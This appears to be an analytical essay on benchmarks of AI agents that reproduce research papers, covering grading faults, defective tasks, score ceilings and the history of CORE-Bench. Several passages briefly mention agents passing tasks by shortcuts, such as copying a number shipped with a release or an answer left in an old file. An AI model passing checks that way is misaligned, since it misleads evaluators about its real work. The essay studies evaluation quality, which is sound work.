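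In one of these disputes, a mathematical claim covered values of α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 in 60 cases and found that the claim failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 and saw a miss near 0.66, which they attributed to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks. If ProCreations' calculation is right, the claim is false as stated, even if it holds at 0.1. Each verdict was reasonable given the evidence in its logbook, but a count of verdicts would include one success and one failure for the same claim.

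The scoring may have made the problem worse. According to the same recount, a verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy test one, and an inconclusive test none. This rightly gave participants no reason to prefer agreeing with a paper over disagreeing, but it also rewarded them for presenting a small or doubtful test as a full one, and for working fast. The winner submitted 363 logbooks with 1,941 judged claims in 19 days, or about 100 claims a day, so a person can hardly have examined most of them closely.

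### SAI Labs' test of 168 papers

SAI Labs used its own agents to test the 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation out of 23,918 submissions. The agents extracted the main claims from each paper, downloaded whatever the authors had released, ran the experiments where they could, and compared the results. 机器之心 reports that 104 of the papers had open code and that the company completed 105 reproductions, but does not explain why the second number is higher.

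The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. Press accounts differ on the total from which these papers are drawn. 机器之心 uses the 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, and Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* use the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. The eight papers are 7.6% of the first group and 8.7% of the second, so the choice of total changes little.

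The reproduction rate depends more on what counts as a failure than on how many testable claims a paper needed to be included. Depending on that minimum, the median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. This figure counts experiments that the agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for as failures, along with those that gave a different result. Without those unfinished experiments, the median rises to between 42% and 50%. The study nevertheless describes 58 of the 92 papers, all those outside the 34, as impossible to reproduce. A paper could be among the 58 because half of its experiments were too expensive to run.

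SAI Labs estimated that a complete rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median of the 105 papers at Google Cloud's public prices. For 17 papers it would cost more than $100,000, and for one almost $2.2 million. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so those results cannot be recovered at any price.

Even excluding the unrun experiments, the agents failed to reproduce at least half of the claims in a typical paper. Some of these failures surely come from problems with the papers, as the checkpoint with the wrong share of trained parameters suggests. But agents also choose wrong settings and misread instructions, and none of the three accounts mentions people repeating the failed experiments. SAI Labs' figures are better evidence of how much today's agents can confirm from what authors release than of how many published results are false.

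### The 76 faithful misses in RECLAIM

RECLAIM shows the same difficulty more clearly, because each paper has a single target that fits its GPU allowance. Salunkhe and colleagues ran four agents once on each of the 100 papers, and the grader confirmed 73 of the 400 runs as successful. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best on the Run papers (41%) and the Retrain papers (27%). Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the Reimplement papers, succeeding on five of the 33 (15%), one more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

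A language model then read the record of each run and sorted the runs by what had happened.

| What happened in the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Carried out the method faithfully but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Recovered the target | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
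| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

(The table has 72 successes instead of 73 because one confirmed run received a different label.)

Most of the failures have a visible cause in what the agent did or in the software it had to install, but the largest group, 76 runs, does not. In these runs the agent appears to have followed the right procedure but got the wrong number. The share of runs with correct work would be the official 18% if the language model overlooked a mistake in all 76, and 37% (149 of 400) if all of these misses were due to chance or to faults in the papers.

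Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say how many of the 76 stem from the agents' errors and how many from the papers' own, since they did not reproduce the experiments themselves. Having people reproduce every paper would separate the two, but they decided against it because it was too much work and would have required confirming the intended procedure with each paper's authors.

In their results, faithful misses made up 28% of the runs in which the agent had to train the model (37 of 132), but only 18% of the runs with released weights (24 of 136). Chance variation in training would produce a gap in this direction. So would agent error, since training gives an agent more opportunities to make small mistakes. The 24 misses with released weights are harder to attribute to chance, because evaluating a finished model usually involves less randomness than training one.

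Comparing the agents also hints that some published results may be unreachable. On the papers that required training, Muse Spark 1.2 got at least a partial result in 23 of 33 runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in only nine, yet the agents' rates of full recovery all lay between 15% and 27%. If the remaining misses were mostly the agents' fault, one would expect the better agents to have a larger lead in full recovery too, whereas unreachable targets would hold them all back. The difference between 15% and 27% is only four papers, though, so this pattern could easily change if the runs were repeated.

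Running the authors' own code many times with different seeds would give more direct evidence. If the published number falls within the spread of the results, chance is enough to explain a miss. If it lies well outside, and the code ran with the settings in the paper, the cause is more likely to be the paper, the release or the hardware, and the original training logs could help identify which. For papers without code, a person would have to rebuild the method and check the details with the authors, as the PaperBench builders did when writing their rubrics.

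Many of the experiments could have been run three times within the existing limits. The agents used only 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours that Salunkhe and colleagues granted them, and an average failed run used 29% of its allowance. At their assumed price of $2 per hour, all the unused time is worth under $17,000. A cheaper first step would be to compare the numbers that the four agents got for the same paper, since the records are public. If all four fell short by about the same amount, individual slips would be unlikely to explain it, although a misleading file might have led all the agents to make the same mistake.

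Stronger agents could settle some of the cases too. Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so RECLAIM's success rates may well understate what AI agents can do. If one of the omitted models recovered a target that all four had missed, without trying seeds until one worked, that target would no longer be suspected of having a defect.

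## Questions and graders that reject correct answers

On CORE-Bench, a program compares the agent's answers with the stored ones without checking how the agent worked. An agent that runs the right experiment and gets the right number can therefore still fail if the question has several reasonable readings, the stored answer is wrong, or the comparison is too strict. CORE-Bench has had all three problems, and Nadgir and colleagues describe enough of the affected questions to show how the faults arose.

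### How CORE-Bench grades a number

To allow for chance, Siegel and colleagues built a 95% prediction interval around the results of their three runs of each capsule. If n runs have mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the square root allows for chance in the agent's run, and the 1/n allows for chance in the builders' average. The factor t corrects for estimating the spread from only a few runs. It is 4.303 for three runs and falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows.

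Suppose the three runs give accuracies of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the margin is 4.303 × 0.01 × √(4/3), or about 0.050. The grader accepts anything from 0.870 to 0.970, so an agent that accidentally trained the model on half the data and got 0.88 would pass.

The interval is this wide mostly because there were only three runs. Ten runs with the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval from 0.896 to 0.944, which excludes 0.88. The extra runs would have taken little time, since the capsules run quickly and only 17 questions have answers that vary.

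If a program's results vary greatly between runs, the interval is too wide to exclude any answer. Suppose Siegel and colleagues had kept the capsule whose "spike probability" was 0.42 in one run and 0.78 in the next, and a third run had given 0.60. The interval would have stretched from −0.29 to 1.49, and any probability would have passed.

By design, the interval also rejects about one correct run in 20. Seventeen questions have answers that vary between runs, so a perfect agent would have about one correct answer marked wrong each time it went through all 90 papers.

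The benchmark would reject more correct runs if the builders' three runs happened to land close together. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.01 but the runs come out at 0.919, 0.920 and 0.921. The interval is then 0.915 to 0.925, and a correct run has about a one in three chance of landing in it. Three runs lie this close together only about 1% of the time. But the interval accepts 95% of correct runs only on average, over all the sets of runs the builders might have got. The benchmark uses one set for every agent, so every agent would face the same narrow interval.

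For 164 questions, the answer did not vary. If such an answer was a number, its standard deviation was zero, so the interval had no width and the grader accepted only the stored number. But rounding inside the computer can change the last digit of a correct answer. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, so an agent could fail because of the 16th decimal place. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 announcement by the benchmark's builders, confirmed that the grader had failed correct answers in this way.

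Nadgir and colleagues used the same formula in reverse for their experiment with human participants. If a participant's number did not match the paper's after rounding, the participant ran the code twice more and checked whether the paper's number fell inside the interval around the three new results. Seven of the 33 successful sessions passed this way. This rule makes a match easier when the participant's results vary more. Results of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 would give an interval from 0.40 to 1.40, which contains almost any accuracy a paper might report.

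### Faulty questions and stored answers

Siegel and colleagues wrote questions by opening the results folder after a successful run, choosing an output, and writing an instruction to report it. They identified figures by title, number or what they measured. Someone who writes a question while looking at the answer can easily miss that the description also fits something else in the folder.

One question required the best accuracy on a test dataset without making clear which dataset. If a program reports 0.91 on one dataset and 0.84 on another, an agent could run everything correctly and still submit the number the builders did not intend.

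Another question required a p-value from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether groups of measurements differ. The comparison was labeled "Group 0-2 (Group 1 vs. Group 3)". The results contained three p-values, none of which changed between runs, but the original grader accepted only one. An agent that could not tell which one was required and picked at random would have a two-in-three chance of failing.

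Sometimes the same value appears twice with different rounding. Nadgir and colleagues describe a task whose program writes an accuracy in full to a text file and rounds it in a figure. The ground truth came from the figure, so an agent that submitted the more precise number from the text file failed. In a task on drug sensitivity, the title of one figure gives an AUC in full and the legend rounds it to three decimals. Under each of three scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 computed the full value, 0.4929241, but submitted the legend's 0.493.

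A grader that accepts only one of these forms can favour one scaffold over another. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and 3% from looking at a figure. In CORE-Agent, the benchmark builders' scaffold, it took 21% from text and 31% from figures. If the ground truth is the rounded value shown in a figure, the model is therefore more likely to lose the point in Claude Code, even when it reaches the correct result in both scaffolds.

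Names cause similar problems. In a study of gene activity, a question required the name of the group with the highest median score, but the group's label in the figure differs from its name in the data. An agent that calculated the medians would naturally submit the name from the data, while one that looked at the figure would submit the label. Another question required the colour of a line, but the results contained two plots of the same quantity in different colours. For a true-or-false question, the stored answer was the word "True", and the grader did not accept the equivalent Boolean value.

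The answers in these examples are at least defensible, but for the question about the highest value on a vertical axis, the builders stored the lowest value. The grader therefore fails every agent that reads the plot correctly and passes one that makes the same mistake as the builders. Running the code three times could not have revealed the error, because that only checks whether the plot stays the same. To catch it, someone would have had to read the plot again without seeing the stored answer.

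CORE-Bench counts a task as solved only if the agent gets every question right, so any one of these faults can make an agent fail the whole task. If 2% of questions were faulty, a task with eight questions would have about a 15% chance of containing at least one.

### Answers that seemed stable

A program's answer can vary between runs even if the first three runs agree. One CORE-Bench task, capsule-5801588, asked which line in a plot was highest at the tenth iteration and required its label as the answer. The benchmark's builders got the same label in all three of their runs. After several agents failed the task without any apparent mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the script twice more and found that the answer varied.

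This error is easy to make. If one label comes out highest in 70% of runs, three runs will all give that label about 34% of the time (0.7³). The builders would then store it as the only correct answer, and 30% of correct runs would fail. Ruling this out by repetition takes many more runs. A label that comes out highest 95% of the time still has about a 5% chance of doing so in 59 runs in a row. A quicker check is to look at how close the top two lines are, since a narrow lead can easily reverse in another run.

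In capsule-4299879, the answer is stable only if the agent runs the whole script. The task required a p-value from a bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the data to estimate how much a result could vary by chance. The script sets its random seed at the beginning, so three complete runs give the same p-value. An agent that runs only the bootstrap skips the line that sets the seed and gets different samples. Copying that line may not help, because any earlier step that uses random numbers changes the ones the bootstrap uses.

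Even a small difference can matter. If the bootstrap draws 1,000 samples and the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.007. Two correct calculations could easily give 0.044 and 0.056, and at most one could match the stored number.

It is debatable whether this task is defective. An agent can pass by running the script from the top, and a careful one would notice the seed. However, Nadgir and colleagues let agents skip code they don't need. An agent that does so will almost certainly fail, although its p-value is as good an estimate as the stored one. The grader would accept both approaches if its interval were built from bootstrap runs under many seeds.

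A correct answer can also depend on software versions. In capsule-2675546, the agent has to read a value from an ROC curve, which plots a classifier's rate of correct detections against its rate of false alarms. The original paper's runs used Python 3.6. With Python 3.12 and newer libraries, the same script gives a different answer. Repeating a run in one environment cannot reveal this problem because the versions stay the same. At the hard level, the agent has no Dockerfile showing which versions the builders used. If the README or the code makes the version clear, the agent is at fault for ignoring it. Otherwise, success depends on a choice of versions that has little to do with the agent's skill.

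### The repaired grader

In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues relaxed the grader in several ways. Any such change could make a grader that rejected correct answers start accepting incorrect ones, so it matters which additional answers it now accepts.

They widened both ends of each interval by the default tolerance of `np.isclose`, a function in the numerical library NumPy. That tolerance is one part in 100,000 plus 0.00000001. If the stored answer is 0.6, any value from about 0.599994 to 0.600006 now passes, which is more than enough to allow for differences in the last digit.

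Few wrong experiments would produce a result that close to the correct answer. On a test set of 10,000 images, one extra correct prediction changes the accuracy by 0.0001, at least ten times the tolerance. But the grader can accept wrong answers when the correct answer is a very large or very small number. If the correct answer is a count of 250,000, the grader also accepts 250,002, which could come from a slightly wrong filter. If the correct answer is a p-value of 0.000000001, it accepts zero. Builders can avoid the problem with counts by requiring whole numbers to match exactly. The tolerance doesn't narrow intervals that were already too wide, so the agent that got 0.88 in the earlier example would still pass.

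The repaired grader also accepts an unrounded result when the stored answer is rounded. If the stored answer is 0.493 and the grader rounds the agent's number to three decimals before comparing, everything from 0.4925 to 0.4935 passes. This adds little risk, because a wrong result of 0.4931 would also have passed the old grader if the agent had rounded it before submitting. The risk is greater when the stored answer has fewer digits. If the builders stored an accuracy as 0.9, any result between 0.85 and 0.95 rounds to it. Storing more digits would fix this.

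The tolerance alone could not have solved the rounding problem, because 0.4929241 and 0.493 differ by about 0.00008, some 15 times what `np.isclose` allows for numbers of that size. Nadgir and colleagues listed both values as correct for that question.

They did the same for several other questions with more than one defensible answer, and the risk of passing an agent that guessed or made a mistake varies among them. Accepting both names for the same group of samples is safe, because an agent has to identify the right group to give either name. Treating the word "True" and the logical value as equal is also safe. Accepting two colours in the colour question is riskier. If each plot has four lines in the same four colours, arranged differently, an agent that guesses has a one in two chance of passing instead of one in four, and an agent that picks the wrong line may still name an accepted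 colour.

The three p-values are the most doubtful case. Nadgir and colleagues accept all three because each appears in the results and none varies between runs. That shows the values are reproducible, but not that each one answers the question. If only one belongs to the comparison the builders meant, an agent can now pass with a p-value from a different comparison. The agent must still produce the results to find any of the three, so the question still tests whether it can run the code, but no longer whether it can tell which result is which.

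Rewriting the question to name the table or file would avoid this, but every agent would then have to attempt the task again, because the old answers were to a different question. If the builders accept several answers instead, they can regrade old runs without repeating them. Nadgir and colleagues edited some questions and accepted more answers to others.

UK AISI's *inspect ai.scorer* documents a general-purpose grading tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The tool ignores currency symbols and thousands separators when it compares numbers, but it does not ignore percent signs, because "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. A question writer who wants to accept "60%" has to list it as a second correct answer. This default is sensible because only the question writer knows which meaning is right.

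None of these repairs helps when the correct label changes from run to run. If the builders accepted only one label, correct runs that produced a different one would fail, but accepting every label that had ever ranked first would let an agent pass by naming any of them. Nadgir and colleagues classify tasks with unpredictable results as unsolvable.

### Mistakes in a rubric

A single mistake in a PaperBench rubric has a limited effect on the score because the rubrics give partial credit. For example, a rubric item might wrongly require a batch size of 64 when the experiment used 32. If the item has a quarter of the weight in its branch, and the branch has a tenth of the weight for the paper, a correct submission loses 2.5% of its score on that paper. On CORE-Bench, a similar mistake in one question would make the agent fail the whole task.

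But a small loss is also harder to notice. If every strong agent fails the same CORE-Bench task, someone is likely to investigate. An agent that gets 60% on a PaperBench paper has usually lost credit on many items, and one marked wrong unfairly looks like the rest. Checking them all by hand is slow, since Starace and colleagues found that grading a single replication attempt can take a human expert tens of hours.

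A language model that grades against a rubric can repeat the rubric's mistakes. If the paper used a batch size of 32 but the rubric requires 64, the model will fail every agent that correctly used 32. Comparing the model's marks with those of human experts doesn't expose the error if the experts use the same rubric, because both will fail the submission and their agreement will count as evidence that the grader works. To find the mistake, someone has to check the rubric item against the paper or the original code. Each paper's author helped write its PaperBench rubric, which should make such mistakes less common, but an author can still misremember a setting or overlook one item among hundreds.

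## How defective tasks limit and distort scores

When a defect in a task makes an agent fail, it lowers the agent's score only if the agent would otherwise have passed. Better agents would have passed more of these tasks, so the loss grows as agents improve.

### A model of the score

Let d be the share of a benchmark's tasks that are wrongly failed and e the share that are wrongly passed. Assume that agents always fail the wrongly failed tasks and always pass the wrongly passed ones. The remaining share, 1 − d − e, is sound, and the agent passes a fraction p of those tasks. Its score is

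e + (1 − d − e)p

A perfect agent has p = 1, so its score is 1 − d, which is the score ceiling. If a benchmark wrongly fails agents on 10% of its tasks, even a perfect agent can't reliably score above 90%.

The agent's failures come from two places. It fails all the wrongly failed tasks, which make up a share d of the benchmark, and it fails a fraction 1 − p of the sound ones. The share of its failures that fall on defective tasks is therefore

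d / [d + (1 − d − e)(1 − p)]

The table shows what happens when 10% of tasks are wrongly failed and none are wrongly passed.

| Success on sound tasks (p) | Score | Failures that fall on defective tasks | Failures that repairs would turn into passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% | 66% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% | 91% |

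The last column is lower because an agent might fail a defective task even if it were repaired. If repaired tasks are as hard as the others, the agent would pass a fraction p of them, so dp replaces d in the numerator. This substitution makes a large difference for a weak agent. Repairing every defect would raise the 18% score by only 2 points, compared with 9.5 points for the 85.5% score.

The number of defective tasks is the same in every row. As the agent improves, it fails less often for other reasons, so defective tasks make up a larger share of its failures. They account for about one in ten failures for the agent at 20% and about seven in ten for the agent at 95%.

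Defective tasks also hide improvement among high-scoring agents. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are defective and every agent fails them. An agent that improves from 95% to 99% on the sound tasks has eliminated four-fifths of its genuine failures, but its overall score rises only from 85.5% to 89.1%, so its overall failure rate falls by only about a quarter.

To see the effect of wrongly passed tasks, it helps to rearrange the score as

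p + e(1 − p) − dp

The agent gains e(1 − p) from tasks that it passes but would have failed on merit, and loses dp from tasks that it fails but would have passed. If 10% of tasks fail every agent and another 10% pass every agent, an agent with p = 20% scores 26% and one with p = 95% scores 86%. A true gain of 75 points therefore appears as a gain of 60. The two errors cancel when p = e/(d + e), which is 50% in this example. The benchmark overstates the ability of agents below that point and understates the ability of those above it.

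### Where the model is too simple

Some defects cause only a fraction of correct runs to fail. If the top line in a plot changes from run to run and the stored label matches it 70% of the time, the task counts as 0.3 of a wrongly failed task. The score ceiling is then an average over many runs, and an agent can exceed it in a single run by chance.

Agents also differ in how often they pass tasks with shortcuts. An agent that never looks through the repository won't find an answer left there. Nadgir and colleagues argue that weaker agents on CORE-Bench did not get far enough into the tasks to use many shortcuts. If so, e grows as agents improve, and wrongly passed tasks inflate the scores of weak agents less than they do in the model.

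The most serious problem is that defects are not spread evenly over easy and hard tasks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Agents keep failing a defective task, so it looks hard. Complicated experiments probably also give builders more chances to make mistakes, so some defective tasks would be hard even after repair. In that case, repairs would raise an agent's score by less than dp.

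Building a harder benchmark by keeping the tasks that agents fail most can raise the share of defective tasks. Suppose that defects in 10 of 100 tasks cause agents to be wrongly failed, and the builder keeps the 40 tasks with the lowest pass rates. All 10 defective tasks will probably be among them, which would raise their share from 10% to 25%.

Human difficulty ratings avoid some of this circularity. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark of astrophysics papers, agents tended to do better on tasks that people had rated as easier. When ratings predict agents' results this way, a task that people consider easy but every agent fails is worth inspecting.

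### Partial credit

When a paper's result can't be recovered, an agent on PaperBench loses only the rubric weight for matching that result. In a hypothetical paper, the main experiment might be worth half the score and two smaller experiments a quarter each. Within each experiment, writing the code would earn half the credit, running it a quarter, and matching the result a quarter.

If the main result came from a lucky run that nobody can repeat, a perfect agent loses a quarter of half the score, or 12.5 percentage points, and can score at most 87.5%. If the main experiment's dataset has disappeared, the agent also can't run the experiment, and the maximum falls to 75%. Under all-or-nothing grading, the maximum would be zero in both cases.

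If one paper in a set of 20 has the unrepeatable result, the highest possible score for the whole set is 99.4% with partial credit and 95% without it. If all 20 papers had the same defect, it would be 87.5% with partial credit and zero without it.

Unrecoverable results have little effect on the scores of agents that would earn little credit for matching results anyway. In the main test by Starace and colleagues, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall. It earned 35.4% of the credit for code, 1.8% of the credit for running it and 0.7% of the credit for matching results, so unrecoverable results can hardly have affected its score. They would have a much larger effect on the score of an agent that wrote and ran nearly everything correctly.

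### Estimating the ceiling

Nobody knows d in advance, so evaluators have to estimate the ceiling from agents' attempts. Estimates based on successes tend to be too low because agents also fail sound tasks that are hard, although tasks wrongly marked as passed can raise the estimates.

One approach is to submit the original authors' code to the grader. For CORE-Bench this would give an estimate close to 100%, because the builders derived the ground truth from that code. The estimate would still miss questions with several reasonable answers, where a submitter would need to know which answer the builders had stored. On PaperBench the estimate would be too low. Starace and colleagues do not expect the authors' repositories to earn full marks, because the repositories are often incomplete or buggy, and they lack the script that the benchmark requires to run everything.

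Another approach is to count the tasks that at least one agent has solved. Nadgir and colleagues did this for CORE-Bench v1.1, their repaired version of the hard level, which has 39 tasks. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with three scaffolds. It solved 35 tasks with Claude Code and 32 each with CORE-Agent and the open-source OpenCode, but the outcomes with CORE-Agent and OpenCode differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

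Those two runs failed seven tasks each and differed on 12, so they shared only one failure. Together they solved 38 tasks, and Claude Code solved the remaining one. The best single run scored 90%, but the combined runs show that a score of 100% is possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also solved each task with at least one of its scaffolds.

This is good evidence that few of the 39 tasks are impossible, but it doesn't show that a perfect agent would reliably score 100%. If correct runs pass a task only 30% of the time, ten correct runs will include at least one pass about 97% of the time. The task then counts as solved, even though a perfect agent would fail it in most attempts. Repeated attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. If an agent has a one in four chance of guessing the colour of a line, at least one of 20 guesses will be correct more than 99% of the time.

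When agents are weak, the number of tasks they solve is a large underestimate of the number that can be solved. *ReplicationBench* tested seven models with three attempts per paper, and the best model averaged 22%. For every model, the best of its attempts scored well above its average, so a single run would have missed tasks that the model could do. In RECLAIM, the four agents had 73 successes in total, so all four failed on at least 27 of the 100 targets, and nobody knows how many of those are defective.

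### PaperBench's human baseline

Human attempts can also provide an estimate. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. They collected three independent attempts at each of four PaperBench papers, assigning people to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants got the same paper and addendum as the agents and, in most cases, the same type of GPU. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, but not the authors' code.

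The participants worked part-time over four weeks. After the first week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued. One of these ended after 24 hours of work, so the main comparison covers the other three papers. After 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. The model led in the early hours, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the participants overtook it after about a day.

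The 41.4% figure should not be treated as the ceiling. Forty-eight hours is only six ordinary working days, and the count includes time when participants' experiments were running unattended.

The breakdown of the human score also suggests that people left work unfinished. The best attempts earned 72.4% of the credit for code, 20.4% of the credit for running it and 8.9% of the credit for matching results. If unrecoverable results had been the main obstacle, people would have earned most of the credit for running the experiments, because a wrong number in the paper doesn't stop anyone from running them. Some of the missing credit may still have been impossible to earn, but this experiment doesn't measure how much.

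Published scores for newer systems do not clearly exceed the human score. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives averages of 30.5% and 33.7% for two versions of AiScientist, and 29.5% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. These averages and the human score cover different sets of papers. However, o1 scored 26.6% on the three papers used for the human score and 26.0% on all 20 with a 36-hour limit, so the three do not seem unusually easy or hard.

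LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an unverified score of 63.5% that Moonshot AI reported for its Kimi K2.5. That would be above the human score if it came from the full benchmark, but it may come from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code and gives much higher scores. The same o1 agent scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev. If Kimi K2.5's score is from Code-Dev, it should be compared with the 72.4% that people earned for code, which is higher. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.5, so one of them may already have passed the human score.

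### Telling the top agents apart

When several agents score near the highest attainable score, the differences between them can become too small to measure. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that score, they call it stagnation.

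Their test compares the best score, s₁, with the score in kth place, sₖ, where k is normally 5. Scores are fractions between 0 and 1. The standard error of the difference is

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + sₖ(1 − sₖ)/m]

where m is the effective number of tasks. The two agents count as indistinguishable if s₁ − sₖ is at most 1.96 × SE.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of tasks. Nadgir and colleagues applied this test to CORE-Bench v1.1, where √39 is about 6.24. The best agent solved all 39 tasks and the fifth-best solved 38, or 97.4%. The perfect score contributes nothing to the standard error, so SE = √(0.974 × 0.026/6.24), or about 0.063. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of 12.4 percentage points, but the gap between the two agents is only 2.6 points.

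The usual formula for 39 independent tasks uses m = 39 rather than its square root, which lowers the threshold to 5.0 points. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root to reduce the effective size because their 60 benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had extremely small standard errors. This is a reasonable way to compare benchmarks of very different sizes, but it makes the test insensitive on a small one. With m = √39, the test can distinguish an agent that solves all 39 tasks only from agents that solve 24 or fewer, compared with 35 or fewer when m = 39.

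The choice also affects the saturation index, which Akhtar and colleagues define as exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by its standard error. The top two scores on CORE-Bench v1.1 are too close to separate under either formula, but its index is 0.85 ("high") with the square root of the number of tasks and 0.36 ("moderate") with all 39 tasks. Across their whole collection, switching formulas changed the order of the benchmarks little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label.

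Both versions of the formula treat the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. Since the agents attempted the same tasks, it is more direct to look only at the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed any of these tasks. With five such tasks, one agent or the other would pass all of them about 6% of the time, and with six, about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, an agent with 39 passes can therefore be distinguished from one with 33 but not from one with 34.

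Defects can also make a benchmark look saturated at a lower score. Akhtar and colleagues list faults in the benchmark among the possible causes of stagnation. They use the best observed score in place of the true ceiling, which is usually unknown. If defects hold every strong agent to about 85%, the scores will cluster there even if the agents still differ in ability.

They also found more saturation among the 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems than among the other 20. This doesn't show that defects cause saturation, because the benchmarks with known problems were on average almost two years older, so models had more time to improve on them and researchers had more time to find the problems.

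### How a few defects change the ranking

A task that every agent fails lowers all scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. Rankings change when a defect affects some agents more than others, and on a small benchmark very few such tasks are enough to change them. Each task in CORE-Bench v1.1 is worth 2.6 points. Nadgir and colleagues report 20 runs of the benchmark with different models, scaffolds and settings, and 12 of those runs passed between 36 and 39 tasks.

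A hypothetical benchmark has 36 sound tasks and three defective ones. Agent A passes 35 of the sound tasks and agent B passes 33. For two of the defective tasks, the builders stored a rounded value from a figure as the expected answer. Agent A reads the exact value from the program's text output and fails both, while agent B reads the figures and passes both. The third defective task has its answer in an old file, which agent B finds and copies. Agent A tries to run the experiment and fails. Agent A scores 35 out of 39 and agent B scores 36, so agent B ranks first even though agent A did better on the sound tasks.

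Defects can change which agent ranks higher even if they favour neither. Suppose each agent passes or fails each of the three defective tasks at random, with even odds, and agent A leads by one on the sound tasks. Agent B will tie or beat agent A overall about 34% of the time, and beat it about 11% of the time.

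## How CORE-Bench's errors came to light, 2024 to 2026

When Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench in September 2024, the best agent solved about 21% of the tasks at the hard level. The benchmark's developers declared that level solved in December 2025. In June 2026, Nadgir and several of the developers reported faults in 31 of the level's 45 tasks.

| Date | Model and scaffold | Tasks and grading | Solved |
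|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o, CORE-Agent | 45 tasks, original grader | 21.5% (mean of three runs) |
| By November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | 45 tasks, original grader | 23 (51.1%) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | 45 tasks, original grader | 19 (42.2%) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 45 tasks, original grader | 35 (77.8%) |
| December 2025 | The same run | 44 tasks, corrected by hand | 42 (95.5%) |
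| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 39 tasks of v1.1 | 35 (89.7%) |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent | 39 tasks of v1.1 | 32 (82.1%) |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent | 39 tasks of v1.1 | 39 (100%) |

### Agents that could not install the software

The agent that scored 21% in 2024 was CORE-Agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark's builders had adapted CORE-Agent from AutoGPT, a general-purpose program. The agent solved 14 of the 45 tasks in at least one of its three runs, but only four in all three.

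The agents' main obstacle was installing packages. Siegel and colleagues saw agents repeatedly try to install the same library until they reached the $4 limit on model fees per task. Raising the limit to $10 lifted GPT-4o's score on the development papers only from 26% to 31%. At the medium level, where the agent gets a Dockerfile and doesn't have to work out which software to install, the same model and scaffold solved 58% of the tasks.

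An agent that never gets the code running has no result to compare with the stored answer. The 31 tasks that GPT-4o failed in all three runs therefore gave the builders little evidence about which stored answers were wrong.

### Carlini's submission

By 2025 the builders were running CORE-Bench on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares many models by testing them in the same scaffolds. They had rebuilt CORE-Agent on a Hugging Face library, so the 2025 version is a different program from the one that scored 21%.

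In late November 2025, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) published CORE-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5. Its page for the model, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists scores of 42% with CORE-Agent and 33% with a general-purpose scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with CORE-Agent, so the newer model seemed to perform worse.

Within days Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, told the builders that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. Running the whole benchmark that way cost $87, against $169 with CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Carlini had also found correct answers that the grader rejected. The builders spent three days checking his results and on 3 December 2025, according to HAL's *Insights* page, announced that CORE-Bench was solved.

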